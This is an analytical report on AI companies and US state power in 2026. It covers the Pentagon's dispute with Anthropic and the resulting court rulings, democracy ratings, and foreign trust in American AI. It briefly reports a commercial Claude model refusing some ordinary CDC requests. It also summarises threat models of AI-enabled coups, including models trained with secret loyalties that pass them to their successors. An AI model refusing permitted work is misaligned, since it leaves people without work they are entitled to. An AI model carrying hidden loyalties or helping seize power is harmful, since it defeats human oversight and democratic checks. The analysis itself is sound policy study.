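President Dwight Eisenhower, a retired general, described this danger in his farewell address on January 17, 1961. The United States had no permanent arms industry before the Second World War. By 1961, 3.5 million people worked directly in defense. Eisenhower thought the country needed this industry, but he warned against the "unwarranted influence" of a "military-industrial complex", whether or not anyone sought that influence.

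In his other, less famous warning, Eisenhower said he feared that government money would come to dominate scholars, since the government now paid for much of the country's research. He also feared the reverse, that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite".

The armed forces and their contractors can come to depend on each other without conspiring, because the armed forces want better weapons and contractors want orders. Contractors spread their factories across many congressional districts, so legislators who cancel a weapon put their own voters out of work. Contractors also pay lobbyists and hire former officials. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 14 large contractors employed 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials of the Defense Department in 2019. Officials who hope for such jobs may treat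 a future employer leniently. The armed forces and contractors also both gain if the public overestimates the enemy, and secrecy makes exaggeration hard to check.

The "missile gap" is the best-known example. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence estimated that Moscow might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this supposed gap in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted it because he had seen spy-plane photographs, but he kept them secret. In September 1961, American intelligence used satellite photographs to help produce a new estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. Kennedy's administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Contractors were only part of the cause, since the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted about his missiles and the Air Force favored high estimates.

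Other evidence suggests the military-industrial complex has limited power. Military spending fell from about 9% of national output in 1961 to about 3% in 2000. In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates stopped production of the F-22 fighter, even though the plane had suppliers in 44 states, and the Senate backed him 58 to 40. Contractors seem better at protecting particular weapons than at keeping the whole budget high.

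The government can also reshape the industry that supplies it. At a dinner in 1993, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told defense executives that the shrinking budget could no longer support all their companies. They merged, leaving the Pentagon with fewer suppliers to choose from. A 2022 Pentagon report counted five main aerospace and defense contractors, down from 51 in the 1990s.

### How AI companies differ from arms makers

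Frontier labs depend less on the US government than Lockheed Martin, which gets about three-quarters of its sales from the government and builds fighters to the Pentagon's specifications. The labs earn most of their money from businesses and consumers, and they develop models without waiting for a government order. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, but these companies are large enough to operate without that money.

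AI companies need the government for things such as data center permits, researcher visas and export licenses. The government needs the companies' models for intelligence work and cyber defense, and it has no equivalent of its own. Either side could therefore gain an advantage over the other.

The familiar channels of influence between AI companies and the state already exist. In 2025, investors and executives including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. The Army has commissioned executives from Meta, OpenAI and the software company Palantir as lieutenant colonels in its reserve.

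In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a study of future military technology. Its leaders include Musk and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued, alleging that the project broke a law on open meetings and balanced membership. According to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026), a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's records but has not yet decided the case. The nonprofit that runs the study says participants gain no advantage in winning contracts. Even so, people who sell military technology are helping advise the Pentagon on what it needs, which is close to what Eisenhower feared.

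Labs that warn about China may also profit from the controls and contracts that follow. This doesn't make the warnings false, and Anthropic's low estimate of Huawei's chip production makes China look weaker in at least one respect. But a lead in AI is harder to check than a count of missiles, because it doesn't show up in satellite photos.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the best test so far of whether the state or the AI companies have more power in the relationship. Much of the record comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company passed an 18-month review for a top-secret clearance. It let the Pentagon use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence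 and conduct offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Relations worsened after the capture of Venezuela's president that month. Pentagon officials said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports in the court record identified as the Caracas raid. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

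Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act against it. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential.

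Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

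The Pentagon made the designation formal on March 3, under two laws. The next day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a contract. Michael had just written the memo calling the company an unacceptable threat.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. The company estimated that the full ban could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than its contract was worth. Anthropic's commercial business did not make it independent of the government, because many of its customers also sold to the government and Hegseth could threaten them.

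### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Hegseth said the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a version of Eisenhower's warning about a technological elite. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a use of AI, but neither can remove Amodei. If every supplier could choose which lawful missions to support, private companies would gain a say over national defense.

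The government also had practical worries. Michael said Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. An ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A refusal during a battle could get people killed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

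Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human supervision. It also argued that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing laws weren't written for, so a lawful use could still be dangerous. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't like the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

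The government is right that a company should not run a war, but its argument justifies choosing another supplier rather than punishing this one. "Lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds when the executive interprets the law in secret, as it did to justify the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records.

Foreigners have less at stake in Anthropic's victory than Americans do. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protects only Americans, and the company was willing to support spying and cyberattacks abroad. Its limit on autonomous weapons does more for people in other countries, since they are the most likely targets.

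### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., on March 9, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the punishments on March 26 and ruled for the company on August 27. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and was relying instead on a lack of trust. Lin found that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation did not fit a law about sabotage by an "adversary".

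Even before that ruling, the Justice Department had retreated from Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers said military contractors could still use Claude for other customers' work. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may manipulate a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but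 he thought they made no difference. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The majority also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation. It held that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures but that the error was harmless, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Lin, who had seen much of the same evidence, had concluded that the Pentagon was punishing speech.

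The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, while Lin's order still blocks the wider punishments. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted a rehearing because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

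If the September ruling stands, the government could use a law associated with hostile suppliers against other American companies whose restrictions get in its way, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials warned the court that labs would hesitate to build in safeguards the Pentagon might dislike. The best-known of them served under Presidents Obama and Biden, so they are not neutral, but a future Democratic president could use the same power against a lab that Republicans favor.

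### Requests that are hard to refuse

The government has also influenced the labs without going to court. An executive order gives instructions to federal agencies, so Trump's June 2, 2026 order could bind AI companies only where an existing law gave him power over them. Later that month, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model in stages, starting with vetted partners, because the government asked it to. The request created no legal duty, but the Commerce Department had just used export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models, so OpenAI had reason to think refusing could hurt the company.

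On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. NDTV reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Its commitments apply only to the companies, so they would not stop a government agency from using a model for mass surveillance.

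### Do several labs make a better check than one?

Competition made it easier for the Pentagon to get past Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

It is hard for AI labs to block a government request when the government needs only one of them to agree. Suppose there are four suitable labs and each has a 70% chance of refusing a dangerous request, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In practice, the labs' decisions affect one another. A lab that sees a competitor punished may be quicker to agree, and labs that agree to refuse together could be accused of forming an illegal cartel.

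Having several labs still helps in other ways. No single company can dictate terms to the government, and experts outside the targeted company can challenge official claims. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Technology trade associations also filed one. The dispute became public partly because Anthropic could afford to fight it, which a small contractor might not be able to do.

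A lab becomes harder for the government to punish when it has something the others lack. In April 2026, after the designation, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the NSA had begun using it. But Anthropic's refusal in February did not persuade the Pentagon to accept its limits, and having Mythos did not protect the company from the export order in June. A lab so far ahead that the government could not do without it might refuse more successfully. It would also be the unaccountable technological elite that Eisenhower warned about, and the government would have a strong reason to take control of it.

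Congress could write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law instead of relying on the labs' courage. Those limits would apply to whichever lab the Pentagon chose, and elected officials would set them, as Hegseth says they should.

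## How strong are American democratic checks now, and would they survive advanced AI?

Legal limits on military AI would do little good if a president could ignore them without Congress or the courts stopping him. The main organizations that try to measure how well such checks work in each country all found democratic backsliding in the United States in 2025, meaning a gradual weakening of its elections, liberties or checks on the executive.

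### How V-Dem turns opinions into a score

The most detailed ratings come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It asks experts on each country questions such as whether the legislature would investigate illegal acts by the government. Five or more experts usually answer each question, and most questions use a scale from 0 to 4. A statistical model adjusts for differences in how harsh and consistent the experts are, then produces an estimate with a margin of error.

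V-Dem combines dozens of these estimates into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its electoral index, E, covers elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Its liberal component, L, averages three scores, for limits on the executive by the legislature, limits by the courts, and civil liberties. The liberal democracy index puts them together:

Index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

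The last term keeps a country from scoring well on elections alone or on checks alone. For the United States in 2025, E was 0.74, or 0.62 when raised to the power of 1.585, and L was about 0.76. The formula then gives about 0.58. V-Dem calculates its published score, 0.57, from unrounded figures.

The American score had been 0.75 in 2024, and the fall was by far the country's largest in a single year since V-Dem's estimates begin in 1789. The United States dropped from 20th to 51st and lost the status of liberal democracy, which it had held for more than 50 years. V-Dem now classes it as an electoral democracy, a country with free and fair elections but weaker checks. The true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.62, but even the top of that range is far below 0.75.

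Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, show which parts fell:

| Component | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the president by Congress | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Civil liberties and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Limits on the president by the courts | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Congress still had its legal powers, but the experts thought it had mostly stopped using them. Their rating of its readiness to investigate the executive fell from 3.7 to 2.3 out of 4. In 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders, while the Republican Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters.

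V-Dem's scores for US elections hardly changed, but it rates elections only in years when a country holds national ones, so the 2025 score relied on the 2024 election.

Nord and colleagues calculate that a similar decline took Viktor Orbán more than four years in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan about a decade in Turkey. They write with open alarm and cite critics of Trump at length. V-Dem's steering committee published the same American scores in much calmer language.

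### Do other ratings agree?

Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit also found a decline in American democracy, according to *U.S. democracy ratings hit new lows as public dissatisfaction grows, report finds* (2026), though neither found one as steep as V-Dem's. Freedom House, an American organization, has its analysts and outside advisers score each country on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. The Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of the company that owns *The Economist*, combines expert answers with opinion surveys.

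Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a simpler measure. The group, run by American political scientists, asks hundreds of their colleagues (568 in July 2026) to rate American democracy from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem liberal democracy index | 0–1 | 0.75 (2024) | 0.57 (2025) |
| Freedom House | 0–100 | Above 90 (a decade earlier) | 81 (2025) |
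| Economist Intelligence Unit | 0–10 | 7.85 (2024) | 7.65 (2025) |
| Bright Line Watch | 0–100 | 67 (November 2024) | 60 (July 2026) |

The Bright Line Watch average had fallen as low as 53 in April 2025, so the experts saw some recovery. They had recently given Poland 63, Mexico 60 and Canada 88. Asked to describe the American system, 55% chose free and fair elections with moderate checks on those in power, 41% chose unfair, tilted elections with weak checks, and only 3% thought the checks were strong.

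International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization, reported in its *Global Democracy Report* (September 2026) that nearly half of its 30 measures of American democracy had fallen to their lowest levels since its data began in 1975. These included judicial independence, press freedom and the effectiveness of Congress. But International IDEA takes much of its data from V-Dem, so its report is only partly independent confirmation.

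### Are the experts just gloomy?

Most of these ratings depend on the judgment of experts, who may be influenced by the same worrying news as everyone else. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) looked instead at facts that are easier to count, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail or kill. They found little sign of a global decline in the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, or that leaders might have found subtler ways to weaken democracy. They could not rule out a decline that only expert judgment can detect, but they did not think the evidence established one.

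Other scholars replied that counting involves judgment too, since somebody has to decide whether a journalist died because of her work. V-Dem researchers also tested whether their experts had become more negative in general and found no evidence that they had. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* examined the Bright Line Watch experts, though it could not test Little and Meng's theory directly. It found that experts who answered the surveys more often, worked for V-Dem or criticized the state of American democracy on Twitter were no more pessimistic than the rest.

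*Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, tried to combine the two approaches by using countable facts to predict each country's expert ratings. It found some global backsliding, which began later and was milder than several of the original indices suggested. Little and Meng later wrote, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that they had meant to start a debate rather than settle it.

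This dispute was about the world average before 2024, and the United States in 2025 is a different case. In *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way agreed with Little and Meng that claims of global decline were overstated. Yet Nord and colleagues note that Levitsky thinks the United States has now become a kind of authoritarian state. The events behind the ratings are also public, including the dismissal of inspectors general and executive orders against law firms that had represented Trump's opponents.

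Dislike of Trump does not fully explain the ratings either, because the Bright Line Watch experts gave higher scores in 2026, while he was still president. But the experts have tended to predict more bad events than happen, and Bright Line Watch corrects its forecasts for this. It is therefore much clearer that American democracy has declined than how much it has declined.

### What held up

Courts checked Trump more than Congress did. By early 2026 the administration faced more than 600 lawsuits. Four law firms sued over Trump's orders against them and won, though nine others made deals with him instead. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area over Illinois's objections, and two months later it struck down his emergency tariffs. But the Court has also expanded presidential power, and at least three-quarters of the Bright Line Watch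 experts consider its ruling on independent agencies a threat to democracy.

The press was similarly divided. ABC and Paramount, which owns CBS, each paid at least $15 million to settle lawsuits by Trump that many lawyers thought the companies could have won. But in October 2025, reporters from nearly every major news organization gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept new restrictions on their reporting.

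The Constitution puts the states in charge of running elections, an advantage that Congress and the press lack. In March 2025, Trump ordered that voters show proof of citizenship to register with a federal form, but federal judges blocked the requirement. States can also abuse this power. Texas Republicans redrew their congressional districts in 2025 to gain seats, and California Democrats retaliated. Only 4% of the Bright Line Watch experts think American districts favor neither party.

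The party in power still lost the midterm elections on November 3, 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress, taking at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and about 255 of 435 House seats (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026). Before the vote, Trump had warned that noncitizens would vote in huge numbers and had filed lawsuits in Alaska and California (AP, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*). Afterward, he said he was "absolutely willing to accept those results" (International Business Times, *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms*, 2026).

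This is the best evidence since 2024 that American elections still work, and the kind of fact Little and Meng would count. It doesn't prove the contest was fair, because an opposition can win a tilted election if it gets enough votes. Poland's opposition did in 2023, after the government turned public television into a propaganda outlet. A president who loses by a wide margin also has less to gain from disputing the result than one who loses narrowly in a few states, as Trump did in 2020.

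The new Congress can investigate the administration, block nominees and refuse to fund programs. But Trump has promised to veto its bills, and on these numbers Democrats would need about 35 House Republicans and 13 Republican senators to override a veto. If Congress brought its V-Dem score back to 0.86 and nothing else changed, the formula would give the United States a score of about 0.63, recovering only about a quarter of the loss.

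The recovery may also not last. WYSO's *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (2026) quotes International IDEA's Seema Shah, who says that of democracies that decline and then recover, 90% decline again within five years. Democratic checks may also fail under the presidents who most need checking, because their strength depends so much on who is president. The Bright Line Watch experts expect American democracy to score 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican wins without Trump's endorsement, and 49 if a Republican wins with it.

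### The people a ruler needs

A ruler needs other people to arrest opponents, falsify records or keep soldiers supplied, and any of them might refuse. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders did not carry out orders to drag members out, and many soldiers deliberately moved slowly. Within three hours, 190 members had met and voted unanimously to end martial law.

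An official's refusal to carry out an order also matters when someone else carries it out. In February 2025, at least seven American federal prosecutors resigned rather than help drop a corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams, who had offered to help with Trump's immigration policy. The Justice Department found other lawyers to sign the request and a judge dismissed the case, but the public learned what had happened through the resignations.

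Suppose an unlawful plan needs 20 people in key positions, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 go along is 12% (0.9 to the 20th power). If AI reduces the number of people needed to three, the chance rises to 73%. Amodei described this danger when he warned of too few "fingers on the button". In reality people influence one another, so a few refusals can set off many more.

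In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could seize power even in an established democracy. They are most worried about AI systems that obey whoever heads an institution. A president could replace reluctant officials and soldiers with systems that follow every order, and would no longer have to persuade anyone.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A company executive or an official might train a model to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. If that model helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. Or a few people might keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan and persuade better than any potential opponent.

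The current decline happened without AI, because Congress did not use its own powers. AI would matter more to a president who met serious resistance. Officials who work at computers would probably be easier to replace with AI than soldiers, because armies also need people to move, fuel and repair equipment. A government might want to replace these officials for ordinary reasons such as cost, so their ability to resist a president could disappear without looking like a plot.

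Vote counting is less exposed than some other checks, because the people who do it work for thousands of counties and towns, and a president can't replace them with software of his choosing. Federal courts are more vulnerable than they look, because the marshals who enforce their orders work for the Justice Department. AI could also help journalists, defense lawyers and congressional investigators.

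### If the winner's advantage also applies at home

Many supporters of a race with China believe that the first country with superintelligent AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that this belief undermines the case for racing. If superintelligent AI could overpower China, whoever controlled it in Washington could presumably overpower Congress, the courts and the voters as well. Katzke and Futerman also think racing increases the risk of war and of losing control of AI, and conclude that the United States and China would both do better to cooperate.

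A defender of the American lead could answer that the advantage will be smaller than that. A smaller advantage would reduce the danger at home, but it would also reduce the danger from a Chinese lead, which is the main reason for racing. A defender could also argue that some kinds of power do not work at home. Truman's monopoly on the atomic bomb gave him no hold over the Senate, because he could not realistically use it on his own country. That argument holds for nuclear weapons, but AI that can monitor, persuade and administer would be at least as useful against citizens as against foreigners.

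### What the safeguards would need

Davidson and colleagues propose not centralizing development of the most advanced AI in a single project unless other risks require it. With several projects, outsiders would have AI good enough to detect and resist a plot to seize power. In November 2024, however, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that surpasses human abilities.

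For this to work, the projects would have to stay close in ability and free of any one person's control. Both conditions are fragile, because AI that speeds up its own development could carry one lab far ahead of the others, and a president has legal powers over all of them. More projects would also give spies more targets and add pressure to cut corners on safety. Even if several labs stayed level, this would protect Americans mainly against a monopoly on the best AI, and much less against a president who can find one cooperative lab, as the Pentagon did after Anthropic refused.

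AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders. American soldiers have a duty to disobey orders that are clearly illegal, and Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to follow similar rules. For instance, a system might refuse to help anyone stop an election winner from taking office.

The refusals would work only if the government could not train them away or get a version of the model without them. Outside auditors would have to check each model for hidden loyalties, which nobody can yet do reliably. Someone would also have to decide what the law means in disputed cases, and few people would want a company or its software to make the final decision. A short list of clear prohibitions would be easier to defend than a general duty to judge every order.

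Even good rules could fail in every copy of a model at once, because the copies will tend to make the same decision, whereas soldiers each make their own. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person control enough of it to carry out a coup. The appeals court ruling against Anthropic may discourage labs from building refusals into their models.

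Shared oversight would give Congress and the courts some control over what the president's AI can do. For example, the government could be required to get a court's approval before changing the rules a military system follows, and to log every instruction in a record that investigators could read but officials could not erase. Overseers would need expert help, as they do with other secret programs, and courts would need someone with enough information to bring a case.

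Congress's performance in 2025 showed that a majority that supports the president may decline to investigate him, so the law would also have to give the minority party its own right to see the records and send in inspectors. A president would probably resist this, and it would make leaks more likely. But without it, the safeguard would tend to disappear when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency.

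None of these safeguards is in place for the most advanced AI. The claim that an American lead would be democratic is therefore partly a prediction about institutions that have recently weakened and that AI may weaken further. The 2026 election makes the prediction more plausible, because voters showed that they could still take Congress away from the president's party. It is weaker evidence of whether anybody could stop a president between elections, the protection that matters most to people abroad, who cannot vote. In an interview reported in Observator News' *Democraţia din SUA a ajuns la cel mai scăzut nivel* (2026), International IDEA's secretary-general, Kevin Casas-Zamora, argued that a government that ignores limits on its power at home will ignore them abroad too, though he also said that independent judges were sustaining the American system.

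The safeguards can work only if they exist before a president gains an AI advantage large enough to defeat them. The new Congress could put them in the annual defense bill, which members of both parties are reluctant to see fail. When Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, both houses overrode the veto within ten days.

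## Do allies and the Global South trust American AI leadership?

People outside the United States cannot vote for a Congress that might restrain the president, but pollsters often ask them what they think of the country. Their answers show whether people who would have to live with a commanding American lead in AI expect Washington to take account of them, though they can't show how Washington would use that lead.

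### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked adults in 25 countries how much they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively (*Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025). Between February and May 2026 it asked 13,696 adults in 12 other countries the same question (*Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?*, 2026). The table gives the medians from both surveys. About half the countries were above each median and half below.

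| Trusted to regulate AI | 25 countries, 2025 | 12 countries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 43% |

In 2025, people in most of the European countries surveyed distrusted the United States on AI regulation, although most of their governments are US allies. Trust was much higher in parts of the Global South, where at least six in ten people in Nigeria, India and Kenya trusted the United States, as did at least half in Indonesia and South Africa. Americans trusted the EU (43%) almost as much as their own country (44%).

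The 12 places in the 2026 survey were mostly middle-income. China came first in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. The United States came first only in the Philippines. The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) describes people in middle-income countries as becoming more trusting of China on AI. These two surveys can't show that shift, because no country was in both.

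The wording also limits what the answers mean. A German who thinks Washington regulates AI too little would say no, even if she were happy for American companies to lead. Many people also seem to answer according to their general opinion of the United States. In Turkey in 2025, 57% of those who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who disliked it.

### Allies lose confidence

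That general opinion has become much worse. Pew asked 42,151 adults in 36 countries about the United States in early 2026. The Korea Times' *6 in 10 globally hold negative view of US* (2026) gives medians of 37% favorable and 57% unfavorable. In South Korea, the favorable share fell from 61% to 45% in a year.

Pew also asked whether the United States considers other countries' interests in its foreign policy, which is close to asking whether it is benevolent. Only 32% said it considers those interests (Gökmen 2026, *Global confidence in Trump remains low, fewer say US is reliable partner*). In Germany, the share fell from 60% to 23% in three years. Most people in middle-income countries said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs (Schulman 2026, *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*).

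Opinion was more evenly divided on whether the United States is a reliable partner, with 47% saying yes and 50% no. But World Journal's *丕優36國民調* (2026) reports that trust in US reliability has fallen steeply among allies since 2022. The share of Canadians who called the United States reliable dropped from 83% to 35%, and the share of Japanese from 76% to 59%. The figure fell by 52 percentage points in Sweden and by more than 30 in Britain, France, Italy and Spain. It rose only in Hungary, whose prime minister at the time, Viktor Orbán, was an ally of President Trump.

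Foreign opinion of the United States can change sharply with the president. When Biden replaced Trump in 2021, the median favorable rating of the country rose from 34% to 62% across 12 countries that Pew surveyed before and after the change. Defenders of American leadership can therefore argue that foreigners dislike Trump rather than the country, and that opinion could recover just as quickly after 2028. But swings this large are a problem for a government that plans to run its hospitals on American AI for twenty years.

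Pew finished its interviews on May 13, 2026, a month before Washington cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. The figures therefore include reactions to the war with Iran but not to the cutoff.

### Joining Washington and preparing for trouble

Governments have acted as if they trust the United States more than their citizens do. In December 2025 Washington launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration, and India joined the following February.

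Joining is weak evidence of trust, though. These countries want American chips and models whatever they think of Washington, and a government that worries about losing access has good reason to join. Many also keep other options open. "Everyone is hedging," a former Kazakh diplomat told The Korea Times. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and three weeks later became a founding member of China's rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan has an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia, and Chinese investment there reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

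Indonesia has joined the Chinese organization and wants to work with both sides, and Singapore is considering joining. The State Department has warned that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while they play a substantial part in promoting "a competing vision for super intelligence". If it enforces that rule, Pax Silica members will get access to American technology but lose some freedom to deal with China.

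Governments are also paying for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that they can control. The idea predates the current quarrels. In 2018, the technologist Kai-Fu Lee predicted that some countries might have to become a "vassal state" of the United States or China to get AI. *Vassals vs. Rivals* (Chavez, 2023) describes early attempts to avoid this, including French public investment in AI companies and a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer. More recently, South Korea chose five teams to build national models, and Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million.

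Such projects often still depend on the United States. The United Arab Emirates trained Falcon, its national model, on Amazon's cloud. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, built a platform on a Chinese open model but also has a deal for Nvidia's chips. France's Mistral comes closer to independence. In October 2026 it released a model that outperformed some advanced Chinese ones.

Whether a national model is worth the money depends partly on how far it trails the best AI. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) distinguishes how fast the best AI improves from how much better it is than cheap or open alternatives. A country can manage without American permission if the best AI improves slowly and the alternatives are nearly as good. If the best AI improves fast and nothing else comes close, Washington will have the means and the motive to restrict access, even for friends.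 Anthropic had extended its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the June order.

A commanding American lead would produce that second situation. Winter-Levy thinks some countries could then best protect themselves by controlling something the United States needs, such as the Netherlands' chipmaking machines or Kazakhstan's minerals. Most countries have nothing comparable, and for them a national model would be a fallback for essential services rather than a way to keep up.

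Pooling resources might help middle powers such as India, France and Japan, which are influential but far behind the United States and China in AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them alone can match either country, but that together they can keep a meaningful degree of choice. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests combining Indian talent, French low-carbon computing and Japanese hardware, much as European countries combined their aircraft makers to create Airbus. The group could then threaten to switch to open models if Washington restricted access. But the threat would be much weaker if the United States were years ahead.

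Bosticco (2026), in *Why the United States Needs Europe*, argues that the United States should offer allies a stake instead of exploiting their dependence, because Europe is both a huge market for American technology and a coproducer of it. Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* reports that fear of an American "kill switch" is already pushing European governments toward digital sovereignty, though in early 2026 it still described a shift of government contracts to local suppliers as more of a risk than a reality. So far, distrust has led allies to take some precautions but not to stop buying American technology.

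### The digital colonialism critique

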